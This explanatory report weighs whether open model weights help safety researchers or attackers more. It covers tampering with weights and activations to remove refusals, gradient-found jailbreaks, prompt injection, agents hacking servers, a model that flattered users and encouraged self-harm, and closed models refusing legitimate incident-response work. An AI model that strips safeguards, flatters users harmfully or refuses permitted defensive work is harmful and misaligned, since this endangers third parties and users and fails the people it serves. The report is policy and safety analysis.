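# Open model weights as a tool for both safety researchers and attackers

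## What access to a model's weights allows

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's outputs fit the training examples. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight, and they include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, but in August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

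Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Safety researchers use the weights to find and repair dangerous behaviour, while attackers use them to remove safeguards, meaning any measures inside the model or around it that are meant to stop harmful use. Which side gains more is disputed, and depends on what a person can do only with access to the weights.

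### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a user types "How do I pick a lock?" The model splits the text into fragments, turns each fragment into a list of numbers, and passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, combines the results, and passes new numbers to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, exist only while the model processes this question, whereas the weights stay the same from one question to the next. After the last layer, the model has a score for every fragment that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next fragment.

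A toy model with three weights can show what else access to the weights allows. Let x₁ = 2 stand for how strongly the question concerns locks, and x₂ = 1 for how strongly it asks for a method. The model computes a single activation, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and uses it to compute a score for opening the reply with "Sorry", s = w₃h. With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 1.5, the activation is 2 and the score is 3. If the only other possible opening, "First", always scores 1, the softmax function gives "Sorry" a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%, so the model usually refuses.

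A gradient measures how much a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Raising w₃ by 0.1 raises s by 0.2, so the gradient of s with respect to w₃ is 2; with respect to the input x₁ it is 0.75. Training consists largely of this calculation, repeated: compute the gradient for every weight, nudge each weight in the direction that improves the output, go on to the next example. The same calculation also works on the input, where it indicates which change to the question would move the reply most. (Real text comes in whole words, which can't be nudged by a tenth, so in language models this search is clumsier than the sum suggests.)

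After its first and largest round of training, a model will continue almost any text. The developer then fine-tunes it to decline certain requests, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. In the toy model, w₃ might have started at 0, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 27%, before safety training raised it to 1.5. Any information about locks is stored in other weights, which safety training left unchanged.

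Someone who can change the weights can therefore push w₃ back down. Access to the activations also lets someone set h to zero while the model runs, which gives the same 27% without changing any weights. Both are tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations to alter its behaviour. A researcher may tamper with a model as a test, to draw out its full ability when it does not show it by default (called elicitation), and an attacker may do the same thing to get the answer.

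Real models have billions of weights, and refusal is unlikely to depend on a single one, but changing the weights can still remove it, as in the toy example. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, reviews the experiments and describes the safety behaviour that fine-tuning installs as shallow and easy to reverse once the weights are available. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of effort this reversal takes, and it can vary.

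### Levels of access

Researchers who study AI audits sort access by how much of a model's interior an outsider can reach. Black-box access lets a person only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the interior, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token. White-box access lets a person read and change weights, activations and gradients. A separate kind of access covers documents and data, including training data, code, design decisions and the developer's own test results, and need not involve the running model.

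An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access to the model but usually includes little of its documentation and data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models released as weights alone; the American OLMo series and the Swiss Apertus 1.5 also come with their training data and code. Without the data, it is hard for researchers to trace a flaw in the weights to its cause. Attackers are also hindered, because published data would let them see, for example, which languages have few safety examples.

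Hosted services can fall between these levels of access. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which changes its weights without revealing them, and the provider can review the training examples first. Under structured access, a provider gives selected people deeper access to the model but still keeps the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an outside examiner needs at least black-box access for an informative audit, and that this carries fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box testing works on any kind of model, and its results reflect what users will encounter when the provider controls the system, as with a closed model. This is much less true of an open-weight model, because some users will run a modified version that the audit didn't cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore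 asks that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Black-box testing is also limited because a finite number of queries can prove that a model has a failure but not that it has none. Examining the model's internals might provide evidence that a failure is absent, though the methods are immature.

### What each side does with the weights

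Of the five abilities that come with downloading a model's weights, the least obvious is full control over the text that goes into the model. A hosted service wraps the user's words in its own format, often adds instructions, and may force the model to reason at length before it answers. This can interfere with harmless research. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted to measure how well models answer multi-step questions when they can't write out their reasoning. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so the experimenter used a workaround through an outside service and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, which can only lower the measured score. A researcher who had the model's weights would not face this problem.

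| Ability | Researcher's use | Attacker's use |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with full control of the text format | Tests the model without the provider's instructions or forced reasoning, and repeats a test under identical conditions | Leaves out the provider's instructions and filters, and makes as many attempts as the hardware allows |
| Reading activations | Looks for internal signs of deception, hidden knowledge or a planted flaw | Locates the internal signal behind refusal in order to suppress it |
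| Computing gradients | Finds failures that ordinary questioning misses, and trains the model against them | Finds inputs that defeat safeguards, and tries them on closed models too |
| Fine-tuning | Measures the worst a modified model could do, and tests repairs | Removes refusal, or specialises the model for a harmful task |
| Running privately and permanently | Studies sensitive material without sending it to a company, and can return to the same model years later | Works without logs or account bans, and ignores later fixes |

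The planted flaw in the second row is part of an auditing game, an experiment in which investigators look for a flaw that others have deliberately put into a model. Auditing games are one of the few ways to test whether an inspection method works, because the people who planted the flaw know what it is.

Outsiders depend on published weights to study a model's activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing graphs that partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an output. The library works on popular open-weight models, but Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, so outsiders who want to use the method need weights from another developer.

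All five abilities have limits. According to Zingg and colleagues, a model's initial training limits what fine-tuning can add, so an attacker can't turn a weak model into an arbitrarily strong one. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is the highly motivated minority.

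### No monitoring and no recall

A provider could in principle offer the first four abilities, or something close to them, through a hosted service. The last row of the table is different because once the weights are public, nobody can monitor how people use them or recall the copies.

The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with open weights, but users can trivially disable them. An attacker who runs the model on his own machine also leaves no trace with the developer. This lack of visibility affects researchers too. Because use is dispersed and invisible, they find it hard to learn how far a model has spread or what people do with it, which makes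 it difficult to collect the evidence that would settle whether attackers or safety researchers gain more from open weights.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how open weights complicate a recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it. A hosting site can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded, so an attacker who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

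Once a laboratory has stored an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, which benefits researchers. A provider may alter or retire a closed model in the middle of a study, and governments can also intervene. Zingg and colleagues mention that US export controls temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### What "symmetry" can mean

People often say that open weights are symmetrical, or "dual-use", and leave it there. The word runs together three different claims.

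Safety researchers and attackers can perform the same operations on open weights because the file works the same way whoever downloads it. Each row of the table describes one operation that serves both purposes. What someone can do in practice also depends on their money, hardware and skill, and on whether they respect the licence terms.

Researchers and attackers can perform the same operations on open weights without necessarily gaining equally from them. After finding a flaw, a researcher still has to devise a repair, show that it works and get others to adopt it, while an attacker needs only one method that works on one copy. Zingg and colleagues accept that the same mechanisms serve repair and attack, and that much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities came from work on open weights. From their review of the literature, they judge that attackers currently have the advantage,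 because robust repairs take substantial resources and attackers can keep using the old version. They say this judgement, which concerns present tools, may need revision. In researchers' favour, a good inspection method can be reused on every later model, including closed ones, while a model stripped of its safeguards becomes less interesting as better ones appear. Finding out which side gains more requires experiments and observation, and the answer may well differ between rows of the table.

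Even equal gains for researchers and attackers do not necessarily cancel out. If researchers use a released model to learn how to detect deception in models, and a criminal uses it to run a fraud, what the researchers learned does not help the fraud victim. Gains cancel only where the defender's use blocks the attacker's, as when a researcher finds a weakness and a developer fixes it before anyone exploits it. Whether that happens is also an empirical question, and a harder one to answer, because it requires comparing different goods and harms that fall on different people.

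### Gains measured against what?

Here, "gain" means the difference between what a person achieves with the weights and what the same person would have achieved without them. A substitute is another model or route that gives someone a comparable ability without the release, and the better the substitute, the smaller the gain. For harmful uses, Bengio and colleagues call this difference marginal risk, the extra risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

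Attackers have options even when a model's weights are not public. They can try to bypass a closed model's refusals through prompts, and Zingg and colleagues report that black-box attacks already succeed at high rates in many cases. They may also misuse a provider's fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that removed a closed model's safety training this way, and adds that the removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Attackers could also steal a closed model's weights, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025.

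The choice of baseline can change the conclusion entirely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts a test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b. On questions about the practical, unwritten knowledge involved in dangerous biological work, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Against a world without open weights that looks like a large gift to attackers. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both already open, did about as well, so that anyone who had either of them gained little from the new release, at least by this measure. (The test compares the scores of models. It does not show what a person could accomplish with any of them.)

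Bengio and colleagues warn that comparing each release only with the last can hide accumulating risk. If every new model adds one unit of risk to what its predecessor offered, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the total has risen by ten units. Because risk can accumulate this way, the date of an older assessment matters. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and to act as capabilities grew.

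Researchers also start from very different baselines. A developer's employees already have white-box access to its models, so publishing the weights gives them no further access. An independent researcher who only needs to query a model can often use a hosted service, as Redwood did with its workaround. One who wants to read activations usually can't do so through a hosted service, and without published weights may have to train a small model and hope the findings carry over to large ones.

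## Arguments from open-source software and published research

Much of the case for open weights comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Programmers often appeal to what Zingg and colleagues call the "many-eyes principle", the idea that if enough independent people review a program, every flaw will look obvious to one of them. Attackers can read the code too, but the flaw doesn't stay open for long, because a reviewer reports it, a programmer fixes it and users install the fix. Open weights bring the same benefit only if each of those steps has a counterpart for language models.

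### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The comparison with software entered American politics in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories. On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. CBS News reported more than 70 companies in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and the number had passed 270 by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI joined over the first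 weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The letter is mostly about cost, competition and customers' control over their own systems, with two paragraphs on security. The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate the attacks. They add that many teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it. They also deny that closed models are safe by default, because intruders can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. At least one real case supports their point about defenders' tools. CBS News reports that Hugging Face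 turned to open-weight models while investigating a break-in, after closed models had refused the work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban on open weights and agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He feared, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He did not claim to have settled the question, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to resolve it.

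Both camps have money at stake. Companies that sell chips or build products on free models benefit when more weights are public. Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture. The Axios article appeared two days before the letter, which OpenAI then signed. Neither the letter nor Amodei's post contains a measurement of who gains. The signatories rely on the history of software, and Amodei relies on the history of vaccines.

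### What decides whether publication helps attackers

The same dispute had arisen earlier over GPT-2, a much weaker model. OpenAI announced this text generator in February 2019 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Other researchers published similar models and defended doing so with arguments from computer security: malicious actors would build their own anyway, knowing about an attack helps people prepare a defence, and secrecy protects nobody. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released the result, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

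Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments about software also apply to AI. They treat the security value of a publication as the harm it helps to prevent minus the harm it makes possible. The harm it makes possible depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from each other, and on whether they can understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether people are willing to work on a solution, whether the solution works, and whether it can be spread to everyone who needs it.

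Publication most helps actors who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have produced it unaided, a range of capability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which actors fall in this zone depends on what is published. Model weights are most useful to people who can run a model but can't pay to train one, including criminal groups with some technical skill and most university safety researchers.

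The framework explains why disclosure usually works for software. Finding a flaw in a program is easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers would probably have found it anyway. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws can be harder to fix outside software. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete fix was to replace the system in each building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

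Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no update can practically remove that habit. Software that detects machine-made content offers limited protection. In tests of Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that others could study it, articles that had passed its detector were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

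They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so their conclusion does not settle whether to release a model. One of their supporting points also applies poorly to weights. They observed that defenders are often large technology companies, which would probably reach the relevant insight without help. That is true of a platform fighting fake accounts, but not of outside researchers who depend on published weights.

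Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the framework to the strongest general-purpose models and also tentatively concluded that open release favors attackers. They noted that a software update normally improves a program for the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Even users who mean no harm, such as someone who makes nude art with an image generator, may therefore have a reason to keep the old version. They concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, though they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point.

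According to the same paper, a developer can handle self-contained bugs, such as interface glitches, with its own staff and a reward scheme. Outside reviewers matter more for behaviours that nobody predicted, which may surface months after release and sometimes only after someone has modified the weights. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in prizes to members of the public who found safety failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions, but few revealed problems that its own testers had missed. Participants had black-box access, so the trial suggests that adding more reviewers is not enough by itself. The many-eyes argument is therefore strongest for work that requires the weights.

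### Comparing a release with its alternatives

Arguments about whether open weights help attackers tend to go wrong in how they account for what attackers could already do without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a six-step test of this added, or marginal, risk and worked through two cases themselves. They also checked seven studies of misuse against the test and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk.

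| Step | Automated search for flaws in software | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
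| Describe existing defences | Companies layer their security, pay for reports of flaws and run the same search tools | Online platforms can take images down |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models depict specific people with little skill required, and there are documented victims |
| Judge how easily society can defend itself | Models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Very hard to stop the models, which run on a phone or laptop; easier to act against distribution |
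| State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for software and considerable for images. The low rating dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption in the last row. CBS News reports that agents built by OpenAI have since hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Those agents ran on a closed developer's models, so the incident does not prove that open weights have shifted the balance between attackers and defenders, but nobody can now assume that models are too weak to matter in cyberattacks.

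The marginal risk test also partly conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out that defense and have researchers ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. The two approaches lead to the same conclusion about technology that attackers already have, since the field can't take it away, but they can lead to different conclusions about a model that a competitor may release next month. If ten developers each justify a release by pointing to the other nine, each can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is small, even though together they could have prevented a large risk.

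Official assessments have mostly adopted the marginal test. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that governments and developers should judge openness this way, and noted that openness may decrease a risk as well as increase it. It credited open weights with helping researchers detect flaws, but warned that nobody can undo a release. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues apply the same test and warn about risks that accumulate from one release to the next. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required the Department of Commerce to report on open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, responded in 2024 by advising the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

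### Four differences between software and language models

In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues revisited the comparison with software and criticized it. They chose a case favorable to openness by considering models whose training data and code are public along with the weights. They found that these models differ from open-source software in four ways: limited reproducibility, difficulty of patching, harm to third parties, and low interpretability.

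If a release is reproducible, outsiders can check that its published parts match. A user of open-source software can build the program from its code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the distributed version. Nobody can do this in practice for a large language model. Retraining is too expensive for almost everyone, and training involves enough randomness that the same code and data will almost certainly give different weights. Researchers have proposed ways to prove how a developer trained a model, but these are fragile, too expensive or workable only for small models of about a billion weights. A dishonest developer could therefore publish harmless data alongside weights trained on something else, and outside reviewers would inspect the wrong data. This matters less to a researcher who studies only the weights, since those are the numbers the model runs on.

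Software is easy to patch because most security fixes change a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updaters deliver them. Developers can't fix a flaw in a model by editing a few lines. They can train the model further or try "unlearning", which aims to erase particular knowledge, but these methods often leave the flaw in place and sometimes only make it harder to detect. The only way to be certain the flaw is gone is to retrain from scratch, which no developer is likely to do after every discovery. Even a retrained model may produce something harmful when all its training examples were harmless, because it composes new text. A successful fix must also reach everyone who has a copy of the model. Some people run it offline and will never hear about the fix, and others have fine-tuned their copy so heavily that the fix is no longer compatible.

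A security flaw in software usually hurts whoever runs the program, or their customers, so the people who can install the fix have a reason to do so. When someone bypasses a model's refusals to get help with a biological weapon, the victims are people who never used the model, and the attacker, who controls the copy that needs fixing, has every reason to leave it unchanged.

Finally, model weights are harder to interpret than source code, which limits what reviewers can find. Programmers write code so that other people can follow it, whereas a model's weights have no clear connection to its behaviour, and the training data is too large for anyone to inspect in the necessary depth. Finding a flaw takes specialised detectors and expertise that few people have. The same difficulty hinders attackers, who can't easily predict the effect of a flaw they try to plant. Readable code doesn't guarantee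 that flaws will be found, either. Zingg and colleagues cite flaws in open-source programs that went unnoticed for years, and a comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities. The companies behind the July letter treat the benefits of transparency as already proven in software, so this evidence weakens their analogy even before it is applied to AI.

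### The patching argument, step by step

Zingg and colleagues conclude that open weights help attackers more than defenders, because patching is difficult and attacks harm third parties. They begin from the finding that access to weights makes attacks more successful or reduces the resources they require. This finding alone doesn't show that attackers benefit more, because a developer can learn from the same attacks and repair the model.

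The developer then needs a repair that works, but the cheap methods are unreliable and the reliable one costs about as much as a new model. The repair must also reach people who hold copies, and there is no established channel for that. Even if it works and every honest user installs it, the attacker's victims are no safer, because the attacker still has the old version and the developer can neither see nor stop its use.

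Suppose 1,000 companies run a faulty program and 950 install the correction. An attacker can then reach only the remaining 50. But suppose 1,000 people hold copies of a faulty model and 950 install the correction. If the attacker is one of the other 50, the public is just as exposed as before.

Zingg and colleagues add that finding a weakness in a language model currently depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and that attackers may be willing to use more than developers because they profit directly. This is the weakest part of the argument, since a large developer has far more computing power than most criminals and strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. But the earlier steps don't depend on it, because the attacker keeps the advantage even if the developer finds the weakness first.

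The conclusion concerns the direction of an effect but not its size. Zingg and colleagues call for research to measure how much risk each published component adds, and they reject general rules such as "closed models are safer".

### Where the conclusion holds

The argument is strongest when the person who holds the model is also the one misusing it. It is weaker for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that another person's model will read, such as a product page that misleads a shopping assistant. The victim is then the model's own user, who has the same incentive to install a fix as a user of ordinary software. The fix may still be unreliable.

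Even when the threat is misuse by someone who holds the weights, research can help protect models other than the released copy. An attacker with the weights already has the model's abilities and can usually remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so gains little when a researcher publishes another way around them. The finding may do nothing to protect that copy, but researchers have already applied lessons from open weights to closed models, as Zingg and colleagues acknowledge.

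Lessons from research on open weights are easiest to apply to closed models. Shevlane and Dafoe list centralisation among the things that make a defence easy to spread, and a hosted service is highly centralised. When its provider adds a filter or replaces the model, every customer gets the change at once, and attackers cannot go back to the old version. However, attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on closed models too, so an attacker may exploit a weakness before any researcher reports it. As with a software flaw, attackers and defenders race to act first, and the race ends when the provider fixes the weakness.

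Later open-weight models can also benefit if their developers apply the lesson before release, but models that are already public remain unchanged. Developers can, for example, filter hazardous material out of the training data, which Zingg and colleagues count among the few safeguards that remain robust when the weights are public.

The patching argument shows that a release creates a lasting loss on one model, while the research it allows may bring gains on many others. The balance depends on whether researchers need the most capable models to learn those lessons. If a weakness found in an older or smaller model also appears in the strongest ones, researchers can learn most of what they need from weights that add little to what attackers already have. The history that Zingg and colleagues describe offers some support for this, because findings carried over from open models to closed ones.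 But Seger and colleagues point out that some abilities appear only in larger models, with no sign of them in smaller predecessors. To study a dangerous ability of that kind, a researcher needs access to a model that has it, and releasing that model openly would give attackers the same ability.

The patching argument is also limited because society can sometimes defend the target when nobody can repair the model. If attackers can use a released model to find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's makers can use the same model to find the flaw and release an update. Defenders with equal tools can then keep up, as the signatories of the July letter expect, provided that they search first and users install the update. Defending people against a pathogen that a model helped create is slower, because a vaccine may take years to develop and distribute. Nobody can recall the weights in either case,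 but releasing them is much more dangerous when defences outside the model are slow.

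## A mathematical model of who gains when weights are released

The marginal risk test compares a release with what attackers could do without it, but attackers differ in their alternatives, and so do defenders. If a laboratory withholds a model, a state intelligence agency may steal the weights or build something comparable within months. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can do neither, and may wait for years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this inequality mathematically, under the name "asymmetric proliferation". Shevlane and Dafoe had already asked whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, and Commey's model gives each group a rate at which it would do so.

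### Three groups and their substitutes

The mathematical model starts with a laboratory that has trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminal groups, have the means to look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds it. They can develop or steal one, buy access through intermediaries, or distil a hosted model by training their own model on its outputs. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and misuse whatever is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that would use the AI model to protect systems.

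A model counts as a substitute only if it is adequate for the ability in question. A model that can find flaws in software may be no use for carrying out a whole intrusion, so one release can have close substitutes for one purpose and none for another. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a yearly rate λ. The paper's baseline λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively. Commey chose these values as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

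### How much a release adds

Suppose an adequate model raises an actor's ability by an amount q. Without a release, the actor gains q only after finding a substitute. If the rate of finding one is 0.95 a year, the chance of success in any one month is about 8%, so the chance of going twelve months without success is roughly (1 − 0.95/12)¹², or 0.37. Using days instead of months gives 0.386, and as the intervals shrink further, the result approaches e^(−0.95), or 0.387. In general, if the rate is λ, the chance that an actor still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt).

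A release at time zero gives everyone the model at once. At time t it therefore makes a difference only to actors who would still have been without a substitute, and the expected gain is

gain = q × e^(−λt)

The side that is slower to find substitutes gains more. At the baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries gain 0.39q one year after release and defenders gain 0.50q. Opportunists have almost no way to find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero and they gain nearly all of q.

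The difference of 0.11q between defenders and sophisticated adversaries is also the lead that the adversaries would have held if the laboratory had kept the model closed. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. Whether it does depends entirely on which group is slower. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, Commey calculates that release adds 0.82q for adversaries and 0.22q for defenders, a ratio of 3.7.

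Who gains more depends on usefulness as well as speed. In the paper's baseline, the released model is somewhat more useful to sophisticated adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). With these values, the formula shows adversaries gaining more at any date in roughly the first seven months, and defenders gaining more after that.

There is some reason to expect wealthy actors to find substitutes first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling, because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Smaller actors can therefore eventually afford a given ability, but the same improvements let the biggest spenders train more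 capable models, so new abilities usually reach them first.

This argument distinguishes actors by wealth, regardless of their intentions, so a large bank may find a substitute as quickly as a hostile state. Commey's baseline compares well-funded attackers with poorly funded defenders, which fits open-source software better than defenders such as a big technology company's security team.

### How valuable defence must be for release to break even

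A release can do more harm than good even if defenders gain more ability from it than sophisticated adversaries do. Commey multiplies the defenders' gain by the value of a unit of defensive ability, and compares the result with the harm. The harm is each adversary's gain multiplied by the damage a unit of ability does in that adversary's hands, plus a penalty because nobody can recall the weights.

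The paper does not work out the break-even point for its baseline rates, so the figures here are this report's own calculation from the paper's formula. The calculation assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone, that a unit of ability does the same harm in the hands of either kind of adversary, and that the irreversibility of release adds no further harm. After one year, the two kinds of adversary have together gained 0.39q + 1.00q = 1.39q, while defenders have gained 0.50q. For release to break even, a unit of ability must therefore do 1.39/0.50, or about 2.8, times as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in adversaries' hands. Without opportunists, the figure would be 0.78. Most of the harm from release in this example therefore comes from opportunists, who could not have found a substitute for the model.

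If nobody has a substitute for an ability, all three rates are zero, each group gains the whole q, and the break-even value falls to 2. The bar for release is lower because substitutes had been reducing the defenders' gain but not the opportunists'. But if defenders can't use the ability at all, as might be nearly true of a model that helps design a pathogen, the loss after one year rises from 1.39 units to 2.

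| Time since release | Sophisticated adversaries' gain | Defenders' gain | Opportunists' gain | Break-even value of a unit of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, or at any time if nobody has a substitute | 1.00q | 1.00q | 1.00q | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q | 1.00q | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | 1.00q | 2.8 |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | 1.00q | 4.7 |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | 1.00q | 8.6 |

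The lower rows assume that opportunists go three years without finding a substitute, which is hard to believe while other developers keep publishing weights. A rival open-weight model is available to all three groups on the same day, so it adds the same amount to all three rates. Suppose such a model arrives after six months on average, a rate of 2 a year, and the baseline rates cover only the other routes. After one year, every gain is 14% of its former size (0.05q, 0.07q and 0.14q), but the break-even value is still 2.8, so the first release matters less but still favours the same side.

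Safeguards released with the weights can lower the break-even value, even though users can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13% through needless refusals. With those numbers, the break-even value after one year drops from 2.8 to about 1.8. The 62% is another illustrative value, and it would be lower wherever opportunists can download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

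### Comparing four release policies

The full model compares four policies. Under controlled access, the laboratory keeps the weights and serves the model to users itself. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public does. Under the other two policies, the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, and the harms grow more than proportionally as attackers pull ahead of defenders. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control as well as security. Later years are discounted at a rate of 0.35 a year, so an ordinary harm three years after release counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Lasting damage from copies that nobody can recall is counted once, at the time of release.

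The defender-first window scores best at the baseline values (−1.07), just ahead of open weights with safeguards (−1.11). Controlled access scores −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

A window protects anyone only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year window has an 11% chance of success, and an endless one would barely improve on that. At the baseline, where defenders finish at a rate of 2.5 a year, a one-year window has a 70% chance.

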